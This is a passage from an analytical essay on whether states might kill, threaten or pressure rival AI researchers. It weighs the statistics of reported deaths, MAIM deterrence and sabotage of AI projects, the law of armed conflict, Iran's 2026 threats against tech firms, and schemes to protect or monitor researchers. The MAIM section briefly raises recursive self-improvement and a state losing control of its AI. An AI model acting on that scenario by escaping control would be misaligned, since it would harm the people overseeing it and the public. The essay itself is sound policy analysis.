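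The same selection affects which details the cases share. According to Particle.news, lawmakers were struck by what several of the missing people had in common, such as having left their phones behind. But someone who takes a phone is easier to find, so people who stay missing for months will often be those who left theirs at home, whatever the reason they disappeared.

An observer could avoid most of these problems by listing the researchers before anyone dies. The rough low estimate was 150 core researchers at the leading AI developers. At the same death rate, about one person on a list of 150 would die every seven years. Three deaths in a single year would happen by chance about once in 2,000 years, and would be well worth investigating. A small community can therefore make unusual deaths easier for outsiders to spot, but only if they list the right people in advance, and they don't know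 who those people are.

### The deaths of Chinese AI scientists

People who share the American list often add five Chinese AI researchers who died prematurely between 2022 and 2025, as if all the deaths were part of one worldwide series. The five included the founder of a large company and university researchers. According to heise online, the publicly stated causes include heart attack, acute illness and altitude sickness. Chinese reports attribute another death to a road accident. No public evidence points to foul play in any of the five deaths, and heise online found no employer, research field or operation that connected these researchers with the Americans.

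Whether five deaths are surprising depends on the size of the group. If about 2,000 people in China were prominent enough for their deaths to make the news, one would expect six deaths in three years, so five would be slightly fewer than expected. If only 200 people were that prominent, one would expect 0.6 deaths, and five or more would happen by chance in about one in 2,500 three-year periods. The larger figure seems more accurate, since China's AI industry employs tens of thousands of researchers and not all of the five were famous. But nobody chose the group before the deaths, so neither calculation is conclusive.

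Overwork is a more popular explanation in China. Many Chinese technology companies have expected staff to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. heise online also describes the deaths as a sign of stress and poor health protection in the industry.

Overwork may well have contributed to a heart attack, but it explains altitude sickness less well. And if five deaths are about what one would expect, there is no excess to explain, whether by overwork or by a plot. Long hours can still be harmful, but the evidence for that comes from studies of many workers rather than from five deaths.

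Outsiders know less about the Chinese deaths than about the American ones. When an American scientist dies suddenly, there may be a coroner's finding, a police statement and court records, and reporters can question the officials involved. In China, outsiders mostly depend on announcements by employers and universities. A lack of evidence of foul play there is therefore weaker grounds for ruling it out than it would be in the United States. That leaves more uncertainty, but it is not a reason to suspect murder.

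### The AI specialist killed in Tehran

Outsiders sometimes know who carried out an attack but can't tell whom the attacker meant to hit. Israel openly acknowledged its bombing campaign of June 2025, for example, but the AI specialist who died in it had no known link to nuclear weapons and may have been killed only because he lived near a building that exploded.

The evidence suggests he was more likely killed because of where he was than because of his work. He was not among the eleven dead whom the Institute for Science and International Security found on the Israeli military's list of senior scientists. Israel was so willing to claim responsibility for killing those it targeted that it would probably have claimed his death too. Tehran also has about nine million people, many of them engineers and academics, so some of the bystanders killed when bombs fall on residential streets will work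 in AI.

But Israel might have had reasons to leave a name out. It could justify killing weapons designers more easily than someone who worked on software, and it might not want to reveal an interest in Iran's military use of AI. Outsiders could settle the question only with Israeli records or testimony from someone involved. If several more AI specialists died in similar strikes, coincidence would become a less likely explanation.

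Depending on how one classifies a single death, states have killed someone for their work on AI once or, as far as we know, never. Iranian colleagues who read about the man's death may have been frightened either way, so the attack could have discouraged AI research in Iran even if nobody planned that.

Intent can be just as unclear when a government uses its courts. During the China Initiative, the US Department of Justice prosecuted academics openly, but it was hard to tell whether officials cared about the undisclosed grants in the charges or wanted scientists to stop working with China. Officials may not all have had the same aim.

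### What quiet pressure leaves behind

Outsiders may never hear about a refused visa, whereas a death gets an obituary. Consulates also turn down many applicants for ordinary reasons and often explain very little, so even people who hear about a refusal can't tell whether it was meant to stop someone's research or was over missing paperwork.

Resignations are more visible but just as hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a group of 2,000 researchers leave their jobs each year. That is 200 departures, and the total would typically vary by about 14 through chance alone. If threats caused a dozen more people to leave, the total would still look normal. An observer would have to ask the people who left why they did, and anyone who had resigned because of a threat would have a strong reason to hide it, perhaps by saying they wanted more time with their family.

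Frontier developers already publish little, so outsiders can also infer less from a lack of publications than Georgy Flyorov could when he noticed the missing physics papers.

Pressure on many people leaves traces in statistics. The clearest example is the rise in scientists leaving the United States after the China Initiative began. Xie and colleagues could detect it from the addresses on papers, without knowing why any one scientist had left. They could do this because the Initiative was public, so they knew when it had started and whom it affected. With covert pressure, outsiders wouldn't know which years or which researchers to compare.

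Such a study is also slow, because papers appear months or years after the work and an academic who has moved may still list her old institution on several of them. Researchers at companies that publish little would hardly appear in it.

Outsiders are more likely to hear about quiet pressure from somebody who experienced it. Suppose each person under pressure has a 5% chance of telling a journalist within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks is 23% with five people and 92% with 50. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, since one frightening example can silence everyone and one person who speaks out can encourage the rest. Still, large campaigns are much harder to keep quiet than small ones. The public learned of China's unpublished travel restrictions this way, from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

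The sources for those reports knew which agencies were involved, so they could name the responsible state. A researcher who gets an anonymous threat can report publicly that somebody tried to frighten her, but she may not know whether it was a foreign intelligence service, a competitor or a stranger who dislikes AI.

### What can be learned from seeing nothing

By December 2026 there was no public evidence that any state was running a campaign of violence against researchers at the leading AI developers. How reassuring this is depends on how likely outsiders would be to notice such a campaign.

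Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of a large violent campaign at 5%, and the chance that outsiders would have noticed such a campaign by now at 90%. These figures imply a 0.5% chance that a campaign exists but has escaped notice, and a 95% chance that there is none. Having seen no sign of a campaign, the observer should lower its probability from 5% to about 0.5%. The table compares this case with quiet pressure on a few people. All the starting figures are invented.

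| | Large violent campaign | Quiet pressure on a few people |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before looking | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that outsiders would have noticed | 90% | 10% |
| Probability after seeing nothing | 0.5% | 47% |

Outside observers have learned a lot about violence but almost nothing about quiet pressure, so the lack of reported threats against AI researchers is only very weak evidence that there haven't been any.

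The 90% chance of noticing is a guess, but it is plausible for the American companies. Their best-known researchers are young, wealthy and famous, with colleagues who already worry about foreign spies. The American list suggests, if anything, that the public sees too many patterns in scientists' deaths. Even if disguising killings as accidents or illness cut the chance of noticing to 50%, the observer should put the probability of a campaign at only about 2.6%.

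Outsiders might not recognise interference in places they see very little of. Someone who worked under a false name in a guarded laboratory could die without any outside colleague knowing he had worked there. The same could happen in a secret government project in a democracy, although families and coroners would still ask questions.

Experts who doubted the American plot also considered what a state would gain. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security group, told CBS News that Iran could achieve nothing strategic by killing 10 or 20 American nuclear scientists, because the United States has thousands. Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said he would have been more suspicious if all the people had worked on one project or weapons system.

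Both arguments are sensible, but they would be less reassuring in AI, which has fewer core researchers, many of whom do work on the same few models. If several people from one company's training team died or disappeared within a few months, Rodgers's test would give grounds for suspicion, which it didn't in 2026. Investigators would still have to find out whether anyone had harmed them, and if so who.

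## Why a state might choose or reject this course

Scott Roecker saw no strategic gain for a foreign state in killing American nuclear scientists, so he doubted that one was doing so. A state considering action against a rival's AI researchers would also have to weigh what it would gain and whether another approach would work better. It could instead restrict the rival's access to chips, sabotage its computers, attack its data centres or negotiate limits that bind both sides.

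### Other ways to slow a rival

Suppose a project's compute would have doubled steadily over the next year, but export controls keep it level. If research speed grows with the square root of labour times compute, the project makes about 16% less progress that year, a delay of roughly two months. To cause the same delay by targeting researchers, a state would have to remove about 30% of the project's labour for the year, or 60% of its human researchers if AI supplies half the labour. At a large company that could mean a hundred people or more, far too many to remove covertly. Doubling is a conservative assumption, since the leading companies' spending on compute has grown much faster than that.

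*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years". But only a few countries control that supply, and a country that loses access has a strong reason to build its own. In a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, for example, former ASML engineers were working on a chipmaking machine.

Cyber sabotage is easier to hide, but its effects may not last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have.

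Iran's drone attacks in March 2026 provide some evidence about the effects of striking data centres. Drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain by landing nearby, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the sites went offline and that banking and payment services had outages. Amazon told customers that its UAE region could not reliably support them, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. These sites sold computing to ordinary businesses, so we can't infer from the attacks how long a frontier developer would need to recover. Such a developer could probably move some of its work elsewhere.

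The table compares the options for slowing a single rival project. The entries are rough judgements.

| Option | Likely delay | Deniability | Reversibility | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on researchers | Weeks to months | High for recruitment and threats; lower for violence | Bans can end; deaths are permanent | Low for recruitment; high for violence |
| Chip controls | Months, possibly years | None | Easy to lift, but the rival may have its own chips by then | Moderate, mostly economic |
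| Cyber sabotage | Days to months | High at first | Mostly reversible | Moderate; high if the damage is severe |
| Attacks on data centres | Months | Low | Slow and expensive to rebuild | Very high |
| Agreed limits | Years, if they hold | Not needed | Either side can withdraw | Low, except for violators |

Targeting researchers makes the most sense for a state that can't control its rival's access to chips, doesn't want a war and would settle for a small delay. Recruitment is the most attractive method because the state also gains the researcher's work. Violence is the least attractive because it risks serious retaliation for a delay that a company might make up within a few months.

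### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the major powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, and that this could keep all of them from racing for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

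"Superintelligence Strategy" bases its argument on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Its example is 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The state that ran the project might then have weapons no rival could resist, or it might lose control of its AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so the paper argues that they would disable the project before it got that far. A government that expected this would have little reason to start.

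The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this sequence known in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They compare this agreement to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

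Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare their work to Cold War writing on nuclear deterrence, which analysed the threat of nuclear war without recommending it.

### What the theory says about scientists

*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses surveillance of scientists but never names them as targets of attack. In a passage on preparing for cyberattacks, it suggests that states could collect information on the "professional activities" of AI developers' scientists. Its escalation ladder also includes spying on staff members' devices. The attacks it lists are on models, code, chips, data centres and power plants, although the top of the ladder includes unspecified threats to things unrelated to AI.

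Hendrycks and colleagues come close to describing this course when they write that "well-placed or extorted insiders" could sabotage a project. Extorting an employee is targeting in the wide sense that includes threats, but here the state wants to use the employee's access rather than deprive the project of her work. They also warn that officials might pressure a researcher from an American company when she visits her home country, and not let her leave until she discloses confidential research.

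Their advice on a country's own researchers is the opposite of confinement. They want the United States to make immigration easier for AI scientists, citing a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working there reported significant immigration difficulties. They also oppose removing Chinese nationals from American AI companies, because doing so would drive talent abroad.

Attacks on researchers would fit the theory badly. Under the theory, states would sabotage a project once AI systems had taken over the research, and by then the project would depend on many chips and very few people. Secretly pressuring those people also wouldn't deter their government unless the government found out.

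### Whether the threat would work

A state can only threaten a dangerous project if it can recognise one. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can do so reliably. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to see, but new algorithms also drive progress and are much harder to spot. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold adds that progress may come too suddenly for a rival to respond, and that a rival would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories in the United States alone. Arnold also argues that the necessary spying would raise tensions, partly because a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can also steal its work.

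Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, takes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Since each side knows the other could make such mistakes, each has a reason to strike first.

Arnold suggests tracking talent as well as hardware. This would help somewhat, but staff lists and job moves show little about how far a project has got. METR needed internal data and weeks of interviews at Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. A hostile government would have to get such information by spying.

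In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. Victims may not be able to tell who sabotaged them, and they can rebuild a data centre or move the training run elsewhere. An attack could also escalate. In 2018 the American government said that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that sabotage was more dangerous than letting the United States get ahead.

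MIRI's main objection is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. The prospect of a delay won't deter a government that believes superintelligence would let it dominate the world. A rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely. MIRI's analysis also describes war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects continued, though more slowly. There were only a few of these exercises, but the results fit the record of nuclear programmes, most of which continued after a delay when they lost scientists.

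Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints are about racing to build superintelligence, which would be dangerous whether or not anyone adopted their proposals. They add that MAIM works by disabling a project in advance, so it doesn't depend on identifying an attacker and taking revenge. They also don't think it needs an exact red line. Nobody knows precisely which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Sabotage could also be worth threatening even if it only slowed a determined rival, since the rival would have to spend money protecting its project.

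They are right about attribution, at least for a state that only wants to stop a project. Their answer on red lines is weaker. They propose fully automated AI research as the line and note that most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But if AI already supplies roughly half of Anthropic's research labour, it reached that share without any single step that a rival could have called the start of recursive self-improvement, and it could take over the other half in the same way. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can see more at those stages.

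### Whom the law protects in war

In armed conflict, the law forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The rule comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and most of that addition also binds states that never joined it, such as Israel, Iran and the United States. Scientists who belong to the armed forces don't have this protection, whatever their duties. Most AI researchers are civilians, so whether a state may lawfully attack them depends on what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities.

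The International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance in 2009 that sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

1. It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
2. It causes that harm directly, in one step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
3. Its design is to cause that harm in support of one side and against the other.

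The second condition protects most scientists. The guidance lists research and weapons design as examples of work that causes harm only indirectly, unless it is part of a specific operation. But according to a footnote, some of the experts consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts during the Second World War.

One of those experts, Michael Schmitt of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that what matters is how critical a person's work is to the use of force. He asks whether the person is "an integral facet of the uninterrupted process of defeating the enemy". Israel killed Iranian scientists in June 2025, and Schmitt thinks the public evidence leans towards those attacks having been lawful, but he doesn't have enough facts to be sure.

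Schmitt quotes a 1989 memorandum by Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, which names "civilian scientists occupying key positions in a weapons program" as a prime example of people an enemy might lawfully attack. Frazier cites the same memorandum for the opposite view, that attacking such scientists would break the limits on assassination. The passage Schmitt quotes doesn't support Frazier's reading.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) applies the rules to Palantir, an American company whose Maven software helps armed forces find targets. It concludes that engineers who run such a system during a campaign may lose their protection while they do so, but that most of the company's staff, including those who build its general AI infrastructure, keep theirs. It warns that states could use a test like Schmitt's to suit themselves, since any specialist at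 an important enough company might seem critical.

A researcher who trains a general-purpose model that an army later uses would be even further from the fighting than Palantir's infrastructure engineers. She is clearly protected under the Red Cross guidance, and probably under Schmitt's test, which also requires that the work be done to produce or use a weapon. General research that merely turns out to be useful for a weapon doesn't meet that requirement.

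The two approaches would differ over a civilian who worked on a wartime government project to build AI that could disable the enemy's defences. She would keep her protection under the guidance unless her work was part of a specific operation, but might lose it under Schmitt's test. A government that accepted MAIM's premise that superintelligence would decide who dominates the world could persuade itself that every senior researcher on such a project was critical. Researchers might therefore be legally safer at an ordinary company than in a secret military project. They would lose their civilian protection altogether if the government enlisted them.

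Even when a person is a lawful target, the attacker must take precautions and must not cause excessive harm to bystanders. According to Völkerrechtsblog, technology staff often share their buildings with hundreds of other civilians.

### The law in peacetime

Outside armed conflict, a state can't rely on the rule about direct participation. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, which in practice means that a state may kill only when strictly necessary to protect people from an imminent threat. Research that might produce a dangerous AI system in a few years is far from an imminent threat. A killing in another country also violates that country's sovereignty and its law against murder. US executive orders have banned assassination since the 1970s, although they don't define the word.

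The law is less clear about milder forms of pressure. The main treaty on civil and political rights forbids arbitrary detention and gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but it allows travel limits that are necessary for national security. China has signed this treaty but never ratified it. International law has no general ban on spying or on recruiting another country's experts, though most countries punish people who spy on them. The law therefore restrains states less when they use quiet pressure that outsiders are less likely to notice.

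### Iran's threat to technology companies

On 31 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared eighteen companies legitimate targets. They accused American technology and AI firms of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. They threatened to attack a facility belonging to one of the companies for every further assassination in Iran after 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April.

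The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir. It also included the bank JP Morgan, the aircraft maker Boeing and two UAE firms, one of them the AI company G42, though it is often described as a list of American technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. The Guards advised employees to leave their workplaces at once "to preserve their lives", as TechRepublic's *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms* reports, and told people living within a kilometre to move away.

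*Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that Bahrain's interior ministry soon announced a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian strike, and that a source told the *Financial Times* the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations there. The ministry gave no information about casualties. *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) says that on 2 April the Guards claimed to have hit both Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai. Unlike Oracle, Amazon wasn't on the list, so staff at other unlisted companies couldn't assume that they were safe.

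It is hard to tell how much the threat itself changed where people worked. The New Arab's *Iran just threatened to attack US companies* reports that, because of the war, JP Morgan had already told staff in the region to work from home and Meta had closed its Tel Aviv office.

Iran threatened the companies openly, to punish and deter assassinations, and showed no sign of wanting to slow AI research. The threat still matters for researchers because a state at war publicly declared the offices of technology companies military targets and told the people inside to leave. The declaration didn't make those people lawful targets, and the warning didn't free Iran from its duty to spare civilians who stayed.

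### Protecting researchers

Frazier had proposed three schemes for protecting American AI experts nine months earlier. He notes that the government has rules or security measures for chips, data, algorithms and energy, but no clear strategy for protecting people. He fears that one successful attack would drive other experts out of the field, or to a country that protected them better.

The most ambitious protective measure resembles witness protection. Researchers at serious risk could choose to move to a city with a stronger police presence. Witness protection costs a little over $80,000 per person a year, so covering 750 core researchers would cost about $60 million a year. Frazier expects the true cost to be higher, because few researchers would agree to become anonymous. Still, $80,000 a year is less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a month.

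Frazier's second scheme would subsidise the security that companies already provide. In the third, companies would tell the FBI and other agencies about senior staff's trips abroad, worrying messages and suspicious incidents.

A state would face bigger difficulties than cost. The US Constitution protects freedom of movement, so Frazier insists that any relocation be voluntary. He also admits that gathering researchers in one place could make them easier for an adversary to find, and that officials might misuse what companies told them. He cites Nikolai Vavilov to show that an expert's own government may be a greater danger than an adversary. He suggests that officials consult the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency, when they design a scheme.

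All of the schemes would require the government to know who the leading researchers are, and the third would also require their travel plans. A later government could use the same information to stop the researchers from leaving. Foreign spies would also find it useful, since they would otherwise have to work out which obscure engineers matter. Heavy protection can also damage the research it is meant to preserve. When Iran moved its nuclear scientists into guarded housing, it had to replace those who taught at universities.

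There is no public evidence of a violent campaign against AI researchers, so the case for better company security is much stronger than the case for relocation. Better security is cheap, gives the government little new information, and also protects staff from stalkers and ordinary criminals.

### Limits that both sides accept

A government that fears a rival's AI research could also try to negotiate an end to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, who wrote it, think that superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

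The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and would have inspectors monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. These limits are strict; DeepSeek used about four times the proposed maximum to train R1.

Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without being monitored. The draft therefore also restricts some research.

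Limits on research alone wouldn't be enough either. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If compute stayed the same, the square-root model implies that research would still go at 10–32% of its earlier speed.

To check compliance with the ban, governments would have to watch researchers closely. The full draft (2025) would have each government stay in contact with people who work near the forbidden areas, penalise violations and monitor researchers' employment. Its precedent is a centre established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, auditors stationed inside companies and rewards for whistleblowers. He estimates that a ban would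 have to cover perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, because it must include everyone who could replace the few hundred who may form the core of today's leading projects.

Some of this resembles covert pressure, since officials would question researchers, watch where they worked and punish some of them. But researchers would know the rules in advance and could challenge decisions, at least where courts are independent. Their own government would have consented to the inspections, so an interview wouldn't be a hostile act. A ban that covered every country would leave researchers nowhere to continue the forbidden work, whereas covert pressure on one company tends to put a competitor in the lead.

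Secret projects are the main weakness. About half of the new algorithms behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, according to a study that Scher cites. That is below the draft's limit for monitoring, and Scher knows of no method for reliably finding every group of chips that small. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find hidden projects, and suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. China's reported travel limits on the families of some AI executives would make such an offer harder to accept.

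If AI systems took over the research, a hidden project would need hardly any people who might reveal it. Inspectors would then have to rely mostly on finding the chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet. But both camps would ultimately rely on force and concentrate on chips. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will lead to inspections, while the draft treaty allows its members to disrupt a project that breaks the rules if diplomacy and sanctions fail.

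An agreement could also give governments new ways to mistreat researchers. Scher warns that officials could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A state that already holds its engineers' passports could present this as compliance with the treaty, and foreign inspectors might have little reason to object. Whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk because they let a researcher report her government without giving it new power over her.
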